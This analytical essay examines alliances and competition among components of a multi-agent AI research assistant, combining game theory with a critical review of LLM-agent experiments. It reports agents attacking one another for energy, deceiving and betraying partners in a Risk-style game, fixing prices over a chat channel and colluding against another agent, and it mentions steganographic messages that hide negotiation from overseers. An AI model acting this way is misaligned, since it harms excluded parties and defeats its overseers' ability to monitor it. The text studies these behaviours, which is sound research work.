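The result depends largely on the fourth property, scale invariance, since an arbiter that sums values has the other four. To add Write's values to Check's, the arbiter must treat one unit of Write's reward as worth a certain amount of Check's. Voters in a society may have no agreed way to make such comparisons, but the designers of a research assistant can decide that removing one false claim is worth two minutes of delay and set the scales accordingly.

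The first property is also stronger than many systems need. If the only question is how long to keep checking, Write might rank zero minutes first, Search five and Check ten, with each component ranking other durations lower the further they are from its first choice. Five minutes then beats either alternative by two votes to one, whatever scales the components use. Majority voting works here because the preferences follow this pattern. Preferences among unrelated actions, such as which of three sources to read next, may not follow one like it.

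Finally, the theorem covers only arbiters that base their decisions on the components' preferences alone. Simpkins and Isbell gave the rabbit's arbiter its own reward, for staying alive and eating, and let it learn which module to obey in each situation. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten then did no harm. They describe this as relaxing the last of the five properties, making the arbiter a kind of benevolent dictator. Someone also has to specify the "greater good", and a component now has to appear useful by that measure to gain control.

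A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that such judgements are hard to avoid. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* summarises it for an agent acting for several parties who agree on how likely each outcome is. If no other policy would help one party without hurting another, the agent's policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities. An arbiter that is efficient in this sense therefore behaves as if it had weights for Search, Check and Write, even if nobody chose them. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas are right that an arbiter can't be neutral in the sense they require, but it can still serve the design intent if the designers choose the weights well.

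### No one in charge

Some systems have no arbiter, and each component picks the resource that looks best. In 1989, Jeffrey Kephart, Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman modelled such a system, which they called a computational ecosystem. Their agents had similar preferences and chose between two limited resources using outdated information about what the others were doing. The agents' use of the resources could swing back and forth or become chaotic, fluctuating irregularly in ways that were practically impossible to predict far ahead, and either pattern left all the agents worse off.

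For example, 100 copies of Search might share two servers that can each handle 50 queries a minute, which is enough for every copy if they split evenly. Each copy has data on how busy the servers were a few minutes ago. If the first server was less busy then, all 100 copies send their queries there, so half the queries wait while the second server stands idle. When the data catches up, all the copies switch, and the second server is overloaded instead.

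More computing power wouldn't necessarily stop the swings, because they happen when similar agents react to the same outdated information at the same time. In *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) propose using misinformation selectively. For instance, if some copies of Search see a false reading, the copies won't all switch at once.

No component in such a system needs a new sub-goal or an ally. Each makes a sensible choice given the information it has, and an engineer who tested one copy of Search alone would find nothing wrong with it.

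### Scarcity among language-model agents

Earlier experiments had linked scarcity to aggression in learning agents. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a simple video game, where either agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language-model agents harvested shared resources such as fish, most models available at the time exhausted the stock.

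In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and it gains 50 when it reaches an energy source. An agent that runs out of energy dies. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" other agents to take their energy, but didn't tell them to survive.

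In the test of extreme scarcity, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

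The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's original behaviour may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, since it largely disappeared when the prompt described the situation as a game. But the results are also consistent with GPT-4o continuing a story, because the original prompt, about dying and killing, resembles a survival story and the added sentence makes it resemble something else.

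The attack rates are also less certain than they look, because each probably comes from only six trials. All of them are multiples of one sixth. If there were six trials for each model and prompt, GPT-4o attacked in five of six with one prompt and one of six with the other. A gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the added sentence made no difference.

The two-agent test also had no version with plentiful energy, so it can't show how much scarcity contributed to the aggression. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked in a longer simulation where energy sources grew back, so their attacks didn't require extreme scarcity.

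In another test, agents were told to fetch a treasure. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When a zone of deadly poison lay across the path, three of those seven complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Nothing was scarce in this test, so the results reflect responses to danger rather than competition.

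### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to the research assistant's, in which many AI assistants share a service with a usage limit. Each assistant can use the service heavily or hold back, but can't talk to the others. To make large groups practical, the researchers had three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies in words and then turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one, which gave 9,216 strategies for three games.

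In one of the games, players share a stock, such as a forest. In each of 20 rounds, every player takes either a small or a large amount, and the stock then regrows from what remains. A full stock recovers completely if everyone takes the small amount, but nothing is left after the first round if everyone takes the large amount.

The prompt made a large difference to how often strategies held back. In tests covering every possible sequence of opponents' choices in a short four-player game, GPT-5.4 Mini's group-minded strategies held back 67% of the time and its selfish ones 15%. The figures were 51% and 28% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 33% and 12% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Most strategies appeared to depend more on how much stock remained than on what the other players did. Claude's selfish strategies took a lot early on but seemed more willing to hold back later, when the stock was probably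 running out, so scarcity may have encouraged restraint in them.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table gives the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
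|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The larger groups did much worse, even though the initial stock was four units per player in both group sizes. One player's restraint mattered less in a larger group. A player who holds back saves an eighth of the current stock in a group of 4 but less than a hundredth in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more. Some consist entirely of group-minded players, do well and attract imitators, whereas most groups of 64 contain a similar mixture of players.

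This is selection, as with the engineers who kept copying the early-starting version of Search. It favoured selfishness even though no strategy changed its own goal. However, the players were assistants to different users, with fixed strategies and only two possible actions. The components of a single system may be able to communicate, and their designers can change the rules.

### Scarcity or framing?

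The agents in Leibo's apple game learned from rewards alone and had no prompt whose wording could have influenced them. Scarcity can therefore make learning agents more aggressive without any suggestion that they are in a struggle.

For language-model agents, the evidence for framing is stronger. Changing the attitude in the prompt cut restraint in GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies for the shared stock from 67% to 15%, and in the contest run by Yao and colleagues, advice in the prompt cut bids from 0.5 to 0.2 or less. Within each study, the resource and the rule stayed the same. The GPT-4o result with the single sentence about a game also supports this, but it comes from very few trials.

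Few experiments have changed the shortage while keeping the prompt the same. The nearest is the office test by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, where models took forbidden shortcuts more often when the approved procedure could not succeed. Even then, more than four in five runs stayed within the rules. Scarcity gives a language-model agent a reason to take compute from another, but whether the agent does so seems to depend more on the model and the priorities set in its prompt than on the scarcity itself.

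## When does an alliance pay, and why does it break?

Search can take compute from Check by itself or with Write's help. Whether Search gains from an ally depends on how much the two can secure together, and whether the alliance lasts depends on what each could get from a different partner. Game theorists study this with coalition games, which assign every group of players $S$ a value $v(S)$, the amount the group can secure and divide among its members. If Search and Write can secure 50 units of compute together, their coalition has a value of 50.

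The usual theory assumes that partners keep their agreements, so that only the terms are in question. A division is in the core if no coalition could secure more by breaking away than its members already receive. If $x_i$ is component $i$'s share, the shares must add up to the value of all three components together, and every coalition $S$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\;\ge\;v(S)$$

Small changes in what the coalitions can secure decide whether any division meets these conditions.

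### Any two can take everything

Suppose the three components divide the 100 units by majority vote. Any two can then take all the units for themselves, while a component without a partner may get nothing, so a component benefits from joining an alliance.

But the core is empty. If the shares of Search, Check and Write are $s$, $c$ and $w$, a division in the core would have to satisfy

$$s+c\ge100,\qquad s+w\ge100,\qquad c+w\ge100$$

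Adding the three conditions gives $2(s+c+w)\ge300$, so the components would need at least 150 units, and there are only 100.

As a result, someone can always make a better offer. Suppose Search and Write begin by splitting the compute evenly:

| Agreement | Search | Check | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and Write split the compute | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Check offers Write 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Search offers Check 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
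| Write offers Search 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Both partners in each new agreement get more than they had before, and the component they leave out has an incentive to make the next offer. The bargaining continues even if an agreement includes all three components. If each has a third of the compute, any two can leave the other out and take 50 each. Whenever one component has any compute, the other two have less than 100 between them and could take its share.

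Every alliance in this game is therefore open to a better offer, but a component won't necessarily make one. Finding a new partner may use compute. If forming a new pair uses $k$ units, a division is safe once every pair has at least $100-k$. Adding up the conditions as before gives $200\ge300-3k$, so $k$ must be at least 33⅓, a third of the compute, for any division to be safe.

People sometimes settle even when the core is empty. In an experiment by Szopa, three players had to divide what they could earn together, knowing what each could earn alone or in a pair. Agreement among all three was the most likely result, even with an empty core, and the weakest player usually got more than the theory suggested. Components that have learned from human behaviour might do the same, though the experiment didn't test that.

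Foresight can also hold an alliance together. Suppose Search has 5 votes, Check has 4 and Write has 3, and any component the others exclude permanently loses its votes. Check and Write could exclude Search by 7 votes to 5, but Check could then exclude Write by 4 to 3. In any pair, the stronger member could exclude the weaker one in the same way. If all three components foresee this, they stay together because forming a pair would put its weaker member at risk. If each component had one vote, a pair would be safe because neither member could outvote the other.

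### One component controls the scheduler

Now suppose Search runs the scheduler, but another component must approve every change to it. Search can secure all 100 units with either Check or Write, but those two can secure nothing without Search.

If Search gives Write 30 units for its approval, Check gets nothing, so it would gain by offering its approval for 20. Write can then offer its own for 10, and so on. The core contains only the division that gives Search everything. Search and Check must get at least 100 between them, which leaves nothing for Write. So must Search and Write, which leaves nothing for Check.

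A veto player is one that every successful coalition needs. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe four parties voting on how to divide $100 million. The core is empty in their original version. When they raise the required majority to 80%, no coalition can win without both party A and party B, and any division of the whole sum between those two is in the core.

Check's approval is useful, even if competition drives its price to zero. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, measures this usefulness. It considers every order in which the players could join and averages what each one adds on arrival:

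$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[v(\text{earlier players and } i)-v(\text{earlier players})\Big]$$

Three components can join in six orders. In four of them, Search joins second or third and adds 100 units. In the other two, Search joins first and the next component adds the 100 units, which is Check in one order and Write in the other. Search therefore gets 2/3 of the compute, and Check and Write get 1/6 each.

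The Shapley value credits each component for its average contribution, while the core includes only divisions that no group of components could improve on by acting on its own. A supervising agent could use the Shapley value to assign credit, but the resulting division would be unstable because Search and Write would have about 83 units between them and could get 100 by dropping Check. *Comparing the Core and Shapley Value in an Example* applies both ideas to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution but also needs the support of some temporary members.

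Check and Write could try to improve their position by refusing to deal with Search separately. Search would then need them both, and if the two sides split the gains evenly, Search would get 50 units and the others 25 each. But Search could offer Write 40 to make a separate deal, and Check would have to accept less than that to avoid getting nothing. Check and Write therefore have the most to gain from an alliance but would find it hardest to maintain one, while Search can keep its advantage even if it changes partners often.

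### All three do better together

An alliance is easier to sustain if the components save compute by cooperating. Suppose each of three components can do 20 units of useful work alone, because it uses much of its compute to repeat what the others have done. Two that share their results can do 50 units together, and all three can do 90.

An equal split then gives each component 30. A component that leaves gets 20, and a pair that leaves gets 50 instead of 60. The equal split is therefore in the core, and the alliance of all three holds. Some unequal splits are stable too, such as 40, 30 and 20. But if one component took 41, the other two would have 49 between them and could leave to get 50 as a pair.

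The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives the general condition for a core to exist. The lecture notes *Cooperative Games* explain it with a timetable in which each player divides one unit of time among its coalitions, and each coalition earns its value in proportion to the time its members give it. The core is non-empty if no timetable earns more than everyone working together. Our three components could each spend half their time with each possible partner. The three pairs would then do $3\times\tfrac12\times50=75$ units of work, less than the 90 that all three do together. In the voting game, the same timetable would earn 150, compared with 100 for all three together.

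Here the condition holds as long as each pair does at most 60 units of work. If faster communication raised that to 65, the timetable would yield 97.5 units and the core would be empty. All three together would still do the most work, since a pair and a single component would do only 85 units between them. An improvement that helps pairs can therefore make the full alliance unstable even though breaking it up would waste compute.

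### When the outsider gains

These games all assume that what a coalition can get doesn't depend on what the components outside it do. That assumption fails in the earlier contest for a shared 90 units, where each component had 10 left after subtracting what it used to make its claim.

Suppose Search and Write choose their claims jointly and so act as one competitor. With two competitors, the earlier formula has each side spend $90\times\tfrac14=22.5$ units. Each side receives 45 units and has 22.5 left. Search and Write then have 11.25 each, slightly more than before, while Check, which joined no alliance, goes from 10 to 22.5.

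The alliance benefits its members, but each component would gain more by staying out while the other two form it. Whether Search seeks an ally in this contest may therefore depend on whether it predicts that Check and Write will ally first. The incentive to stay out would change if the allies could also exclude Check from the contest, as two components can in the voting game.

### How large an alliance?

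In 1962, the political scientist William Riker argued that winning alliances tend to be as small as possible. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, he claimed that only minimum winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left, occur when the players' gains and losses cancel out, players can pay one another for support, and everyone is rational and has perfect information. For example, if five components divide 100 units by majority vote, three allies can take 33⅓ units each, but including an unneeded fourth would reduce each share to 25.

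Riker expected people in similar situations to build coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger." Beliefs matter because partners may not do as they promise. Suppose Search always votes with its allies, but each ally votes as promised only 90% of the time. With two allies, Search wins 81% of the time and can expect 27 units. With three, it needs only two of them to vote as promised, so it wins 97% of the time but can expect only 24 units. If the allies are only 80% reliable, Search does slightly better with three, expecting 22.4 units rather than 21.3. Unreliable components should therefore form larger alliances than Riker's principle predicts for perfectly informed ones.

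Political scientists have disputed whether the principle follows even from Riker's own assumptions. Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, questioned the step from a coalition's total to what each member wins. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, answered that the principle fares well if we add a reasonable theory of how such games are settled. But Hardin, in *Hollow Victory*, argued that Riker's proof is inadequate for most games of this kind, and that the principle holds only for a very restricted, highly symmetrical class of games.

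For the research assistant, the most important assumption is probably that gains and losses cancel out. This holds when components vote on how to divide a fixed amount of compute, but not when they save work by sharing results, because leaving one out would then shrink the total gain.

### Keeping a bargain

Search and Write usually have nobody to enforce a deal, so each needs its own reason to keep it. Suppose they agree to make modest claims every hour, where keeping the agreement counts as cooperating and breaking it as defecting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each.

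Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose Search and Write each cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Let $\delta$ be the weight of the next hour's payoff relative to this hour's. Cooperation pays 3 every hour, while betrayal pays 5 once and 1 in every later hour. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\delta\ge\frac12$$

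The weight depends on how much a component values later rewards and how likely the partnership is to continue. If Search values every hour equally, cooperation requires at least a 50% chance of another hour.

Milder punishments sustain cooperation only if the components give future payoffs more weight. If Write copies Search's last move, Search can alternate between defecting and cooperating, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation matches this only if $\delta$ is at least 2/3. Cooperation is never guaranteed, however highly the components value the future, because if Search expects Write to defect every hour, its best response is to defect as well.

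A known end removes the incentive to cooperate. Suppose both components can predict that their budget will run out after ten hours. In the tenth hour neither has a future payoff to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in the ninth hour can't change this, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first hour. Components that don't plan this far ahead may cooperate for most of the period and defect only near the end. An uncertain end would give them more reason to keep cooperating, if the chance of another hour stayed high enough.

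Punishment also depends on memory. A subagent that exists for only one query has no later round in which to punish or reward a partner, unless some record of its behaviour passes to its successors. If Check will replace Write on the same terms, Search loses little when Write refuses to work with it again. The alternative partners that make alliances tempting in the voting game also reduce the penalty for betrayal, unless they learn of it and refuse to deal with Search as well.

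### Copies and readable code

Components that run on the same model may be able to cooperate even if they won't interact again. Suppose Search assigns probability $q$ to Write making the same choice it does. If Search treats its own choice as evidence about Write's, its expected payoff is $3q$ from cooperating and $q+5(1-q)$ from defecting. Cooperation is then better if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

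Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. On a causal view, Search should still defect, because its choice doesn't cause Write's and it gets more by defecting whatever Write does. The reasoning is also hard to apply in practice. Two agents on the same model can have very different prompts and information, so Search can't infer from the shared model alone that Write will make the same choice.

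The dispute matters less if each component can read the other's program before acting. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a game in which players submit programs that read each other's code and then choose the actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. For example, both players might submit a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. The two copies then cooperate. A player who switched to a program that defects would face defection in return, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

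This program is fragile, because even a harmless difference in the code prevents cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. No program can exploit it, because its proof system proves only true statements.

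Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes the proof possible. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Each copy can therefore find a proof that the other will cooperate.

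Complete transparency is rare, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They tested eight simple programs in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and defined transparency as how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the other program's identity, as a fraction of the original uncertainty. In one set of tests, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident of facing a program they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. At that level, every population ended up cooperating in simulations where successful programs spread. Programs with higher confidence thresholds needed more transparency, up to 100% for those that required certainty.

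The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency makes no difference to the possible outcomes if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect, as they would with no information. For example, Search might know which tests Write has passed, but Write could behave differently outside those tests. Reading Write's prompt may not help either, because the prompt doesn't show what the model will do with it.

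Language models can read simple strategies fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies, because formal proofs are hard to use in practice. But an approximate reading can be wrong, so it loses DupocBot's protection against exploitation.

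Agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first of ten stages, then relied mainly on the history of play. These games had only two players, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that experiments with more players could show whether two agents pair up to beat a third.

### Finding partners

Three components can divide into groups in only five ways. They can all stay separate, form one of three possible pairs, or all join together. With more components, the number of ways grows quickly. To count the ways for ten, pick one component and suppose that $k$ of the other nine are outside its group. There are $\binom{9}{k}$ ways to choose those $k$, and $B_k$ ways to divide them into groups of their own, so

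$$B_{10}=\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{9}{k}B_k=115{,}975$$

A component that is only trying to improve its own outcome can ignore most of these possibilities. It can belong to only 512 possible groups, including the group in which it is alone, and it may need to consider only a few likely partners. The large number of arrangements makes it hard to find the best one for the whole system, but doesn't make it hard for one component to find a group that looks better for itself.

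In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether language-model agents could form stable groups. They used hedonic games, in which each player's preferences depend only on who else is in its group. Six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, formed teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, the agents compared their teams with the alternatives, and one agent could move. A set of teams counted as stable if no agent preferred to move by itself to another team or to work alone.

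With a plain prompt, 41.8% of trials ended in stable teams, compared with 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step and 73.2% when the prompt also told them to consider each team's skills and the coordination overhead. Even with this last prompt, the share of stable trials fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Agents that answered repeated questions consistently also tended to form more stable teams, which makes sense because an agent whose answers keep changing will keep switching teams.

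The theory behind these experiments is weaker than the results suggest. Guo and colleagues prove that stable teams exist, and that agents can reach them, under several conditions. One is that the agents' errors in comparing teams are below about 0.04 on the scale of team values. The errors they measured were between 0.14 and 0.22, so, as they acknowledge, this guarantee doesn't apply. They therefore derive a second result that predicts stable teams in at least 35% of trials, but it relies on a success rate of 0.90 that they estimated from their own trials. With the minimum from their formula, 0.38, the prediction falls to about 15%, which is so low that the observed 73.2% barely tests it.

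There is a more serious problem with the value they assign to a team. They average the team's best scores in the three skills, then subtract a coordination cost that rises with the team's size $n$:

$$v=\text{average of the best scores}-0.15\,n^{1.3}$$

The members share this value equally. With the scores Guo and colleagues report, an agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but at most 0.19 in a pair, and less in a larger team. By this measure all six agents should work alone, and the difference is larger than their measured errors. Yet the average team had 2.1 members. The researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2% measures how often the agents were content with their teams, not how often those teams matched the theory.

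The test also considers only one agent's move at a time. Suppose all three components in the voting game share the compute equally. None would gain by leaving alone, because it would get nothing, so the arrangement passes the test. But any two could leave together and get 50 each. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agents would reject the kind of offer that breaks alliances in that game.

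*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the 73.2% figure but gives it for groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Guo and colleagues report 73.2% for six agents and 64.8% for eight. Without an explanation for the difference, the repeated figure isn't good evidence about groups of 16.

Finally, Guo and colleagues assume that agents report their preferences truthfully. Their agents had little reason to lie, since they weren't competing for anything they could keep. But a component that needs compute could gain by exaggerating its skills to attract a partner, or by promising support to two rivals at once.

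## Do AI agents form alliances in experiments?

Guo and colleagues let agents sort themselves into teams, but those agents had nothing to gain at one another's expense. In other experiments, agents do compete. Some researchers put them in an open contest, where alliances break no rules. Others give them a joint objective or a procedure to follow, in which case an alliance may amount to collusion. In both kinds of experiment, seeing two agents act together isn't enough to tell how they came to do so.

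### Negotiated, learned or parallel

Suppose Search and Write both stop sending passages to Check. They may have agreed to this in messages, which would make it a negotiated alliance. They may have learned it over many hours, because each found that skipping Check led to better scores or that the other reciprocated. Or each may have concluded separately that Check isn't worth the wait, perhaps because they run on the same model and reason alike. Such parallel choices can hardly be called an alliance, since neither component takes the other into account.

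AI agents have formed alliances in simulated markets. In a LessWrong post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, rival sellers had an optional chat channel and a prompt that told them only to maximise their profit over the whole session. Models from every major developer used the channel to negotiate price floors. One seller proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle." Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, argue that high prices can persist without any communication or agreement if competitors leave their pricing to the same model, because they then share whatever preference the model has about prices. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* covers steganography, in which agents hide messages inside innocent-looking text, which would let them negotiate without anyone else being able to read the messages.

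Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time. Removing the communication channel prevents agents from negotiating, while removing their memory prevents them from building up a habit. Parallel choices should continue after either change, and also when an agent gets a new partner that behaves quite differently.

### Rivals in the open

Early experiments found that learning agents did not easily form alliances. In 2020, Edward Hughes and colleagues studied games with several players in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Two players could often do better by allying, but each had an incentive to betray the other, and agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed to form alliances. They succeeded when they could sign contracts that the game enforced. Also in 2020, Bowen Baker trained agents whose rewards sometimes included a random share of other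 agents' rewards, and left them uncertain about which agents shared in whose rewards. These agents learned to return favours and form teams. Both results suggest that self-interested learning alone was not enough, and that agents needed either enforced agreements or training in which their rewards sometimes depended on others' rewards.

Language-model agents can talk, and they have learned from a great deal of human writing about deals. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simplified version of the board game Risk for them. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to conquer two secretly assigned regions wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent, but promises are not binding. A player may also send troops to an opponent.

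The players ran on six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. A mixed group of these agents closed a deal in 94% of negotiations, accepted the first offer about two-thirds of the time, and kept 70% of their agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, kept 78%, but it sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the mixed group. The researchers identified deception by reading the agents' private reasoning. An agent can deceive a partner without breaking an agreement, for instance by hiding that they both want the same region.

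In one game, an alliance formed and broke several times. Yellow hid a conflicting objective from Blue, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and restored the alliance to get Blue's troops. On turn 17 Yellow betrayed Blue and won. This game is probably not typical, because agents in the mixed group mostly fought players they weren't negotiating with. The group scored 0.93 and human players 0.85 on a measure of how much a player's negotiating partners differed from the players it attacked, where a higher score means a greater difference.

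O'Neill and colleagues found that humans were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their results don't support their broader claim that humans were less reliable than the agents in general. The humans kept 65% of their agreements and the mixed group kept 70%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The humans still won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22% for the mixed group from the same starting positions. They promised opponents far less support (0.06 promises per deal, compared with 0.38), so part of their advantage may have come from giving less away.

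Agents won 22.2% of games normally, 16.7% when their prompt limited them to one partner, and 12.3% when they could not negotiate at all. If each of the 162 starting positions was played once, these rates correspond to 36, 27 and 20 wins, and the drop from 36 to 27 could easily be chance. The drop to 20 is more convincing, but it measures the effect of excluding one player while the other three could still negotiate with one another. Since only one player can win, alliances can't raise everyone's chances, and an agent may need allies mainly because its rivals have them. Prompting an agent to use deception when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%.

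*TerraLingua* (2026) places agents on a grid where food is limited and lives are short, with no game to win. They can exchange energy, send messages, reproduce and leave written records that outlast them. A language model called the AI Anthropologist analysed the logs. Norms of cooperation, division of labour and attempts at governance emerged. However, a norm that helps a whole population differs from an alliance, which sets some agents against others. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about human institutions, so the agents may have reproduced familiar arrangements rather than discovered that they were beneficial.

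### Measuring collusion as regret

When agents share an objective, an alliance may be detectable from how much it lowers the whole group's score. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure this loss as regret, which is the best total score the agents could have achieved minus the score they did achieve. Suppose three components, Search, Check and Write, must each take one of three jobs. The table shows what each job is worth when a given component does it. Components that choose the same job get nothing.

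| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Check | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Write | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The best total is 20, with Check on job 1, Search on job 2 and Write on job 3. Now suppose Search and Write privately agree to take jobs 1 and 2. Their combined score rises from 11 to 15, but Check falls from 9 to 2 and the total falls to 17, so the regret is 3. In general, if $F(x)$ is the total score for a set of choices $x$, and $x^*$ is the best set, a coalition's choices are collusive by at least $\Delta$ if

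$$F(x^*)-F(x)\;\ge\;\Delta,\qquad \Delta>0$$

Real tasks may have no known optimum, so Nakamura and colleagues also allow $x^*$ to be what the agents choose under normal operation.

The researchers also calculate a coalition advantage, because regret alone can't identify collusion when clumsy agents also fall short of the best total. For each agent, they work out how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. They average this amount separately for coalition members and outsiders, then subtract the coalition's average from the outsiders'. A positive result means coalition members came closer, on average, to their own best choices than outsiders did.

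Coalition advantage can miss the collusion in our example. Once Search and Write hold jobs 1 and 2, Check can't gain by switching, because it would collide with one of them, and Search and Write can't gain by switching either. No agent has any individual regret, so the coalition's advantage is zero, even though Check has lost seven points. The measure works better when outsiders fail to take good options that remain open, perhaps because the coalition misled them.

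A language model judge also reads the agents' messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. Together, the measures distinguish agents that plan to collude and do so, agents that collude without discussing it openly, and agents that plan to collude but don't follow through. Nakamura and colleagues call the last pattern "collusion on paper".

### Plans that came to nothing

In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel. They didn't suggest collusion in the prompts, and they presented the private channel no differently from the public one. Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It had no detectable effect on coalition advantage, which changed by an average of 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19).

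The researchers also report that 11 of the 19 models (57.89%) gained some coalition advantage. This is weak evidence of a tendency to collude, because 19 coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about a third of the time. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Most models could therefore gain an advantage by colluding when told to, but a private channel alone did not reliably lead them to collude.

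The change in the messages is real but hard to interpret. On one version of the judge's scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of unprompted collusion in which an agent tells its partner which task it will take, suggests that the partner choose one that suits its skills, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. This could also be ordinary teamwork. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk than the other agents had, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication.

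GPT-4.1 Mini may be an exception. In a larger test with 50 paired runs, the private channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model after it had already shown a large effect.

Even agents told to collude often did it badly. Pairs of agents on Kimi K2 gained no significant advantage when they could choose their tasks first, although better choices were available. The researchers attribute this to the agents rather than the environment. In another test, colluders who claimed authority or traded favours sometimes did worse than those who used no persuasion, because they all moved towards the same attractive task and collided. A plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward worked better than prompts that urged deception and manipulation.

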